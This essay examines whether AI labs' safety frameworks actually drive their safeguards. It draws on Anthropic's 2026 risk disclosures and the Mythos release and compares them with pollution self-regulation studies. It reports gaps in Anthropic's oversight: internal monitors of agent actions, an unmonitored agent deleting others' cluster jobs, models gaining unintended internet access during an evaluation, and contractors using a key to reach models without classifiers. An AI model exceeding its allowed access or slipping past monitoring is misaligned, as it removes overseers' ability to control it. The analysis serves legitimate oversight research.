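The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that the company disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. Outside vendors supply Anthropic with people who chat with its models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the bioweapon classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic, which came to roughly 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. A flag meant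 only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a dangerous conversation later meant going back to the raw transcripts.

The danger in this channel was not obviously smaller. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic left vetting to the vendors and admitted that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It also thought an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who tries to provoke harmful answers.

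One would expect this gap both from a company that protects only what the public sees and from one that cares about the danger but checks its systems badly. The two explanations differ more in what the company would do after finding the gap.

Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially useful for both good and harmful purposes. Anthropic also raised the risk rating in its February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms, from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade.

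A company that cared only about its image would probably have fixed the flag and kept quiet. According to thezvi, much of what Anthropic revealed in the report was voluntary, and he had expected mistakes at least as bad. But Anthropic chose which failures to describe, and it redacted at least one incident in full. The disclosure therefore supports the explanation that the company was worried but careless, but doesn't prove it.

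The gap is stronger evidence about the framework. When Anthropic switched on the classifiers, its policy required protection against persistent attempts at misuse, but the process for checking compliance did not catch 133 million unprotected exchanges. An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company closed gaps quickly once it knew about them, but the framework had not led it to look for them.

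Comparing models gives more support to the safety explanation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had given older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lighter safeguards because they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. It applied tighter rules to newer models, covering a wider range of biology questions. Commercial reasons explain this pattern poorly, because blocking more questions on the best models annoys the customers who pay most. However, The Next Web notes that Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year.

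Safeguards on internal use are another test of a company's reasons, because outsiders cannot see them. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of Claude. According to thezvi, one automated monitor checks what Claude writes in the most common tools that let it act on a computer, and a second samples a quarter of the cases where an action in those tools might have a serious effect. Staff then read about 50 of the most concerning records a week. A company moved only by customers and publicity would have little reason to pay for this.

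The coverage still has gaps. One employee whose use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster, and it accidentally deleted other people's jobs. Anthropic also failed to notice for some time that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 instances during an evaluation. It discovered this in a large review after the events at OpenAI. The timing fits the row for worry better than the one for the framework, since the framework had not changed and a rival's accident had just shown what could go wrong.

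### Whether the safeguard outlasted the rule

If a company drops a rule but keeps the safeguard, the rule was not necessary by then, whereas a safeguard that disappears with the rule probably depended on it. Researchers rarely get a clean test of this because companies tend to change rules and safeguards together.

Anthropic introduced its classifiers under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and kept them after the February 2026 rewrite dropped the general pledge to stop. But the new policy still commits Anthropic to maintaining protections against chemical and biological weapons, so this doesn't show whether the company would keep the classifiers without that commitment.

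The change of threshold in May 2026 is more revealing. Anthropic reported in August that its models may significantly help relevant attackers, which is roughly what the old threshold for new kinds of weapons described, but that they do not meet the revised threshold. A company that did only what its thresholds required could have relaxed its safeguards. Instead, according to thezvi, Anthropic combined the looser wording with "draconian" classifiers on biology. Worry about the danger explains these classifiers better than the revised threshold does, but fear of a lawsuit or a scandal might explain them too.

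A safeguard can also survive because it has become cheap to run, as Anthropic's classifiers have. The company may have built the first version because of a rule, even if it no longer needs one to keep running the latest version. Checking whether a safeguard outlasts the rule therefore shows why a company keeps it today, but gives little evidence of why the company first built it.

Companies sometimes adopt a safety practice before their policies require it. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work, and explained that its policy did not yet rely on such a report because the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. It published a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, again without the threshold requiring it. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy required regular risk reports. The policy mostly recorded what the company had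 already begun to do, so an observer who looked only at the policy would wrongly credit it with the reports.

Rules that are easy to follow provide a useful hoop test, because a company that treats its framework as binding should at least keep the promises that take little effort. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and then gave itself a longer interval between evaluations. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* alleges a more serious lapse involving the company's most capable model at the time. A three-day delay barely counts against the framework, but the missed publication, if true, would count for more because outsiders would have lacked the company's view of the danger when they most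 needed it.

### Companies without the same rule

Another test is whether companies without a framework add the same safeguard. If they do, something other than the framework is enough to produce it.

Suitable companies to compare are hard to find. Anthropic's main American rivals all have frameworks, and Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind share structural features with Anthropic's. Amodei would call this a sign that good practices spread. Dubach points out that the companies may have developed similar documents in parallel, under similar regulatory pressure. California's SB 53 now requires a framework, so almost no large American company is left for comparison.

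Companies that publish their model weights are a poor comparison. Their customers can run the models on their own machines, where the developer cannot impose a classifier or block an account. If such a company has no classifier, that may be because it publishes its weights rather than because it lacks a framework. A better comparison would be a company without a framework that sells similar customers access to a closed model of similar ability, but by late 2026 there may be no such company.

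Rivals also influence one another, which makes them poor comparisons for each other. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, safeguards would weaken everywhere at once. Someone comparing Anthropic with its rivals would then see no difference and might conclude that its earlier commitments had never mattered.

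Unequal disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. Anthropic therefore looks worse on the contractor gap than companies that never checked for one or didn't publish what they found.

### Countries and sales channels

A dangerous ability is equally dangerous everywhere, but a law usually applies only within one country. A restriction that applies in only one country is therefore strong evidence that the company added it for legal reasons. For example, SpaceXAI blocked pornographic images only for people with British internet addresses.

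A restriction that is wider than a law is only weak evidence that the law did not prompt it. A company may apply one country's rule everywhere because running two versions costs more than running one, or because it cannot tell where its users are. The American export order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, yet Americans lost access too. When California was about to regulate companion chatbots, Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors well beyond that state.

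Differences between sales channels also need careful interpretation. Suppose a company runs a classifier in its own app but not when a cloud provider sells the same model. The model's danger cannot explain this difference, because the model is the same in both places. Negotiation with the cloud provider or a technical problem might explain it. Anthropic has said that how well it verifies customers depends on the channel, which could reflect either reason.

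The exemptions can help identify a company's reasons. If large buyers use the looser channel, and the company loosened it during contract talks, customers are the most likely explanation. If nobody at the company had thought about the looser channel, as with the contractors, the difference is better evidence of the quality of the company's checks than of its reasons.

### Who pays for the safeguard

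Outsiders can infer a company's motive from a costly safeguard only if the safeguard costs more than the company could hope to gain from it commercially. Suppose a delay costs a company $100 million in lost sales and earns it goodwill worth $50 million. A company interested only in profit would not delay. But if its leaders would also pay up to $60 million for the extra safety, the total benefit would be $110 million and the company would delay. Outsiders could then infer that the leaders value safety beyond its effect on profit. If the goodwill were worth $120 million, both kinds of company would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about their motives.

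The value of goodwill is the hardest number to estimate. Share prices are not a reliable measure of it, for the same reasons that an event study of Anthropic's first days of trading is weak. But an observer can often tell who pays for a safeguard, and a cost that falls on other people is poor evidence of the company's reasons.

The biology restrictions are an example of this. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic stopped a scientist who was using Claude to prepare a grant application on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The scientist wanted to create mutations that would help the virus spread and escape the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines, but Anthropic found signs that this project was meant for a military research body. The company said it could not always tell weapons work from medical research and chose to block when in doubt. If it sometimes blocks an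 honest researcher, Anthropic loses one account, while the researcher and future patients bear most of the loss. The policy may be right, but it required little sacrifice from Anthropic.

Withholding a model is more expensive, though the cost depends on what the company does with the model. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its stronger internal model, Model 2, from the public, but it recovered part of that loss because its staff could use the model for research and rivals could not copy it. According to thezvi, in Anthropic's test of how often a model can find the cause of past problems in the company's research, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time and Claude Mythos 5 50.3%. He lists several plausible reasons for withholding Model 2, including that it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other companies.

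Anthropic's refusal to loosen limits for the Pentagon hurt the company directly, and the customer itself made the threat. Dubach adds that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, finding that the government had probably punished it for speaking publicly. Anthropic could not have counted on that ruling when it refused, so an observer should judge the harm as it looked in February. Either way, the refusal is evidence about Anthropic's leaders, not about the framework.

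Dubach prefers evidence from November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive, or a merger, and he declined both. Dubach calls this the most expensive signal of credibility Amodei could have sent. Amodei did refuse a large opportunity, but it was a risky one, since the board had just fired Sam Altman and soon had to take him back. Amodei might also have preferred to run his own company for reasons unrelated to safety.

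### Comparing companies before and after

Economists often study a policy by comparing the change in a group that adopted it with the change in a group that did not. The method, called difference-in-differences, could in principle measure framework pull. Suppose researchers record how many days each company takes to test a model before release. The numbers are invented:

| Companies | Before the frameworks | After the frameworks | Change |
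|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a framework | 40 days | 70 days | +30 |
| Did not adopt one | 35 days | 55 days | +20 |

effect of the framework = 30 − 20 = 10 days

The difference-in-differences estimate of the frameworks' effect is 10 days, after subtracting the gap that already existed between the groups and the growth that happened in both. If we looked only at the adopters, we would attribute all 30 extra days to the frameworks, and if we compared the groups only in the later period, we would attribute 15, the gap between 70 and 55.

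The answer is right only if the adopters would have changed by the same 20 days without their frameworks. Economists call this assumption parallel trends and check it by seeing whether the groups followed similar trends for years beforehand. Here there is little history to check, because companies had sold general-purpose chatbots for less than a year when Anthropic wrote the first framework.

The calculation also cannot separate the effects of events that reached the same companies at almost the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, while the success of ChatGPT was bringing customers, regulators and critics to all three. If their models also became much more capable, testing would have taken longer with or without a policy.

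With so few companies, one chance event can also change the result. Suppose the two non-adopters went from 30 to 50 days and from 40 to 60, which gives the averages in the table. If late chips had delayed the second company's release by another 20 days, the group's average would have risen by 30 days, to 65 instead of 55, and the estimated effect of the frameworks would fall from 10 days to zero.

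Even if both adopters lengthened their testing more than both non-adopters did, the evidence would be weak. There are six ways to pick two companies out of four, so chance alone would produce this result one time in six. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty.

Influence between companies also biases the estimate. If the frameworks led non-adopters to test for five days longer too, perhaps to satisfy recruits or customers who had seen the adopters do it, the true effect on adopters would be 15 days, but the estimate would still be 10. Studying more releases from the same few companies would not solve this, because each company's releases share the same managers and policy. The method works better in industries where many firms adopt a rule in different years.

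### Records that would settle cases

For AI companies, internal records are more promising than statistics. The most useful record would be the launch plan from the day before a test result arrived. If that plan set a release for 1 March with no classifier, and after the test the company released on 10 April with one, the difference would be a good estimate of how the result and the rules attached to it changed the launch. A dated memo should then record which rule, customer request or legal opinion led to the change, and who approved it.

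The memo should also list the options that the company rejected. Suppose managers considered an immediate release, a release with a classifier and a longer delay. If their lawyers had already ruled out the immediate release, the framework can explain at most the choice between the other two. If the sales and legal teams were happy to release immediately, but managers refused because the model had reached a threshold, the framework clearly influenced the decision. Cases in which managers overrode the framework are just as valuable, but a company is less likely to volunteer them.

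Some of these records evidently exist. For its August risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and revealed that the decision to raise one risk rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also found that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Claude is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it, as the review acknowledged, but the exercise shows how quickly someone with access can find a disagreement that outsiders would never see.

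Employees' questions would also leave dated records. Anthropic updated its internal reporting policy in February 2026 so that staff can ask informally whether something might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy. A log showing that an employee raised such a concern and that the company changed a launch a week later would be strong evidence that the policy prompted the change.

The documents that companies publish are not meant to show why they added a safeguard. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish test summaries, a safety framework, a system card for each covered release and a risk report at least every six months. These would describe what a model can do and how the company manages the risk, but developers would not have to disclose what they would have done without the framework.

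Outside evaluators could supply that if companies let them see the right material. METR has already shown that access makes a difference. Anthropic gave it non-public information about the automated-research section of its February report, which argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it had anticipated, and published its review of the original text together with an updated one, so readers can see what changed under scrutiny.

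METR was judging whether Anthropic's argument about risk held up, not why the company acted. An evaluator asked to explain a safeguard would need the launch plans, the memos, the sales team's objections and the legal advice, which companies guard closely because sharing it can weaken their right to keep it out of court. The evaluator would also need to choose the cases, because a company could offer only decisions in which its framework had prevailed.

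Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer. It did not request one for the August report, which disclosed the contractor gap.

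## What studies of other industries found

Chemical plants are much easier to study than AI companies. Since 1987, thousands of American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Economists can use this data to check whether companies that promised to pollute less did so, and to compare them with companies that made no such promise.

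Like AI companies, these companies had mixed reasons for making promises. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014), economists have suggested that companies join voluntary programs to cut costs, please customers and investors, hide poor performance, or head off new regulation.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry created Responsible Care, its best-known voluntary programme, to repair its reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies harmed careful ones too. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, launched the programme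 and required every member to adopt it.

Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a member had to cut. Each company chose its own targets and reported on its own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. The association could expel members that ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In these respects the programme resembled an AI safety framework, which a company also writes, interprets and grades itself.

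King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They also estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

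Before 1990, members and non-members had been cutting their total emissions at about the same rate. This is some evidence for the parallel trends that a difference-in-differences estimate needs, though it covers only a few years. After 1990, the non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by 10.8 percentage points and the members' by only 1.7:

effect of Responsible Care = 1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points a year

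Taken literally, this means that joining Responsible Care made companies improve more slowly. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not sped up its members' progress, but much less confident that it had slowed them down. When they compared companies with others in the same sector, members again improved more slowly. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

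The non-members may also be a poor comparison group. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside it, pushing those companies to clean up faster. Members may also have reported their 1990 emissions more fully than other companies did, which would make members look dirtier at the start.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies whose plants were dirtier than others of their type. Dirtier companies had a lot to gain because, after an accident, they could cite membership as proof that they had followed accepted practice, much as a company might cite industry custom in a lawsuit. Membership was therefore an unreliable sign of care, and a company's signature on a voluntary AI commitment may be equally unreliable.

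Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises that also protect themselves, such as an AI company's promise to guard its model weights.

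The association later added outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that a defender of the programme responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described compliance and auditing as mandatory parts of Responsible Care.

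Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer members than Responsible Care, that regulation kept the members from competing hard, and that a government regulator could punish a plant that ignored the institute. AI companies are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator inspects their models before release.

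### The 33/50 programme

The EPA ran its own voluntary programme, called 33/50, from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to help cut the country's releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA set no targets for individual companies and did not penalise those that refused or dropped out. Companies that joined received certificates and good publicity, which some already had reason to want. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, companies that featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters had immediately gone to the EPA with pledges to improve.

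Roughly 1,300 companies joined, and by the EPA's count the country reached the 50% goal a year early. But other causes were at work. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, report that these two made up about 14% of the releases in 1988 and fell by 86% during the programme, while the other 15 fell by 40%. Their share of the total cut was therefore roughly:

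(0.14 × 86) ÷ (0.14 × 86 + 0.86 × 40) = 12.0 ÷ 46.4 ≈ 26%

About a quarter of the reduction came from chemicals that companies had to give up anyway. Companies also expected strict new air-pollution standards for the 33/50 chemicals. They could claim credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed, because the baseline was 1988.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, made one of the first serious attempts to separate the programme's effect on emissions from other causes, using data on chemical firms. Because companies chose whether to join, Khanna and Damon first estimated how likely each company was to do so, given its characteristics, and then allowed for this when estimating the programme's effect. They found that participants cut their releases significantly more than they otherwise would have. Public recognition and the chance to avoid future costs from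 lawsuits and regulation were both strong incentives to join. Participation lowered companies' current returns but raised their expected long-run profits.

Not every later study confirmed that result. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Khanna of the earlier study) looked at more industries over a longer period and found that the effect disappeared once they accounted for earlier cuts and the general trend.

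Part of the disagreement came from how researchers counted participants. The EPA treated a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants had signed up. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) therefore compared individual plants. In its data, the participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had joined. The paper found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than the others, and that the effect looked smaller in company-level data. In the preliminary 2008 version, which covered 12,463 plants, the annual rate of reduction was 35% higher at participating plants. Plants that joined in 1991 accounted for the gains, while those that joined later did not do significantly better than plants that never joined.

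Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used plant-level data but found no effect. They studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had all joined the programme, and compared the plants that had signed up with those that had not. All of a company's plants share the good publicity, so a plant gains nothing extra by signing up itself. Releases fell at both kinds of plant, and they concluded that the programme was not the reason.

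The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a company signs up one plant and then keeps its promise by cutting pollution at all its plants. Vidovic and Khanna would find no difference between the plants, even though the promise worked. Bi and Khanna would find an effect, because they also compared these plants with plants of companies that never joined. But companies that joined may have had greener managers who would have cut pollution anyway, and a statistical correction may not remove that difference completely. Comparing models within one AI company has the same problem as comparing plants within one company. If a framework requires a classifier for the strongest model and the company adds it to weaker models too, the comparison will miss the framework's effect.

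Fear of regulation is even harder to detect this way. A new law would bind companies whether or not they had joined a voluntary programme, so if all of them cut pollution to head off the law, participants and non-participants would improve together. Researchers would find that the programme had no effect, although the threat of regulation had worked. This could easily happen in AI, where the same proposed laws would apply to every large developer.

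Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators went easier on companies in the programme, even though the EPA had said they would get no relief from normal enforcement. A voluntary promise can therefore benefit a company by reducing inspections. Participants also kept their releases lower in the three years after the programme ended, so at least some of the change continued after the publicity stopped.

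### Inspectors and customers who check

A company that promises to police itself may only appear to do so. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested what makes companies follow through, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to look for their own violations and report them. Regulators watched some facilities much more closely than others, so the study could compare how well facilities kept their commitments under different amounts of scrutiny.

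Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities that volunteer under threat may only want the regulator to leave them alone, whereas those that volunteer without one probably already meant to improve. Facilities with bad compliance records were the least likely to follow through, although they most needed to improve.

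The main weakness of this evidence is that inspectors do not choose plants at random. They may more often visit troubled plants or plants near their offices. Short and Toffel could still separate a company's promise to regulate itself from the scrutiny that follows it, which outsiders to the AI industry usually see together. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

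Customers can do some of the inspecting. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were certified as meeting international management standards. How far these companies complied still depended on what their customers wanted, how closely the customers monitored them and what penalties the companies expected. But customers may have picked suppliers that were already careful, which would make the monitoring look more effective than it was.

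These results suggest that an AI company would keep its promises about customers' data, which large buyers check, more faithfully than its promises about dangerous biology, even if it made both in the same document.

### Why some pulp mills did more than the law required

*Shades of Green* (2003), by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, examined why some pulp and paper mills pollute much less than the law allows. Gunningham had earlier examined the weaknesses of Responsible Care in his report *Policing Pollution* (1994). The three used pollution records and interviews to study 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, and the American states of Georgia and Washington.

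The study described a mill as needing three kinds of permission to operate. Regulators grant the legal kind, owners and lenders the economic kind, and neighbours and campaigners the social kind. Tighter regulation had produced the largest improvements over time, because it made the whole industry buy expensive equipment. But it explained much less of the difference between mills at any one time, and social pressure and managers' own attitudes explained more.

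Fourteen mills are too few for much statistical testing, and it is hard to judge a manager's commitment without being influenced by the mill's record. But the researchers could see inside the companies, which the economists using national emissions data could not. Regulation had changed all the mills, so someone who compared only the cleanest and dirtiest would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered. Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could likewise show a lot about the influence of their leaders and customers, but very little about the effect of a law that applies to all three.

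### Liability without a change in regulation

Lawsuits and regulation often increase after the same accident, so their effects are hard to separate. Small aircraft are an exception. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, but federal safety rules did not suddenly change when an aircraft reached that age.

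Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok used this cutoff in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) and found that the probability of an accident fell by roughly 14% once the manufacturer's liability ended. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. For example, they flew less at night and filed more flight plans.

The study is good evidence that liability changes users' behaviour. It shows little about whether lawsuits lead a company to build safer products, because the manufacturers had built these aircraft decades earlier and could not redesign them. It also does not show that AI would become safer if Congress protected developers from lawsuits, because pilots protect themselves by taking more care, and someone who uses a model to attack a stranger has no such reason to be careful.

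### What outsiders cannot yet measure in AI

Researchers studying pollution had four things that people studying AI companies mostly lack:

| | In the environmental studies | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measured harm | Yearly releases of each chemical at each plant | Incidents that companies disclose, and their reports to California |
| Many companies | About 1,500 firms in the Responsible Care study | A handful of leading developers |
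| Different starting dates | Plants joined 33/50 over several years | Three leading companies published frameworks within eight months |
| Varying inspections | Regulators watched some plants more than others | Occasional access for outside evaluators |

A study of only a few companies could easily miss an effect as small as the one King and Lenox found. In their sector-adjusted comparison, which used 8,908 yearly observations, members improved more slowly by 0.045 on their scale, with a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty) of 0.014. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so 15 companies followed for six years, or 90 observations, would give a standard error of about 0.14, three times the effect itself.

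*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would get a zero. The researchers also had no comparison group and no scores from before the commitments, so the study can't show whether the promises changed anything. The companies signed in July 2023, September 2023 or July 2024. If someone had recorded the same security measure at each company every few months from 2022, the staggered dates would have allowed a rough version of the 33/50 studies.

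Researchers could also look for cutoffs like the 18-year limit for aircraft. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, so a study could compare companies just above and just below the size limit. But there are probably too few companies near the limit now, and a smaller company might copy the larger ones. Comparing protections against different dangers within one company may be more practical. If a company's framework covers biological weapons but not fraud, researchers could record how its protections against each change when it adopts or rewrites the framework. They would still have to allow for other pressures, as the 33/50 researchers did with the ozone treaty.

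The environmental evidence gives little reason to assume that a promise changes a company's conduct when the company judges its own compliance and loses nothing by failing. Responsible Care did not speed up its members' emission cuts, and economists still disagree about the effect of 33/50, even though anyone could look up each plant's releases. The closest parallel in AI is 2023 to 2025, when safety frameworks in the United States were almost entirely voluntary. Now that SB 53 gives published frameworks some legal force, the comparison best fits policies that remain voluntary, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

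## A worked case: the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained, but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to about 50 organisations, only for security work. Anthropic said the model was too good at hacking for a general release, but within days others suggested less flattering reasons. Anthropic published more about this decision than companies usually do, so outsiders can test those reasons against a fairly detailed record.

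### From internal use to general release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. The public learned of Mythos in March, when a draft announcement leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

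On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

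By the end of April Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that passed certain risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the two share one underlying model. On 12 June the US export order took both offline. By 26 June the government had allowed Mythos to go to selected companies again, in a letter that did not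 mention Fable 5, according to a Semafor report relayed by Reece (2026).

In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger verification programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can now apply for models with fewer blocks, but they still have to qualify.

### Who gave which reason

Anthropic attributed the limited release "largely" to the model's hacking skills, which it said could help attackers as much as defenders. It hoped that a head start would let the organisations that maintain widely used software fix flaws before equally capable models reached people who would exploit them.

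The best-known rival explanation is a shortage of chips. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, suggested that Anthropic might have limited the release because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported on 9 April that OpenAI had sent some of its investors a note after the Mythos announcement, and Quartz (2026) reported that the note pointed to Thompson's analysis. OpenAI put its 2025 computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4.

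The note is weak evidence on its own because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same investors. It also doesn't seem to rest on inside knowledge. None of the passages Kim quotes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* mentions Mythos, and the link to Mythos apparently comes from Thompson rather than OpenAI.

Some observers thought Anthropic might be protecting its lead. Competitors learn something about a model from every release, and they can train their own models on its answers. *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the danger credible but said Anthropic probably also lacked the computing power for a wide release and might want to keep its best models to itself. A limited release could also help sales, since large companies can try the model with usage credits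 before they start paying for it.

The remaining suspicion is that the warnings were marketing. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that a company gains when people think its next model is uniquely powerful, but concluded that there was plenty of substance behind the caution.

Anthropic's replies became firmer over time. When reporters asked about OpenAI's note in April, the company pointed them to remarks by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, that it needed a new computing deal with Google and Broadcom to keep up with its growth. The new capacity would start arriving only in 2027, and the remarks didn't address the accusation. Three weeks later, responding to a report that the White House had objected partly because of scarce computing, a spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door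 for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company has also said the restriction was purely for safety.

The denial was only about whether Anthropic could serve 70 more companies, which was the question that week. A company might easily do that and still be unable to serve millions of people.

### Whether Anthropic's own rules required the restriction

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

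The rest of the document is consistent with the footnote. The policy's thresholds don't cover hacking, and Anthropic judged the model acceptable on the dangers they do cover. It thought its existing protections kept the risk from known biological and chemical weapons very low, though not negligible. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for new kinds of weapons and that this risk would stay low even after a general release. It rated the risk from misaligned behaviour very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also found that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any previous model.

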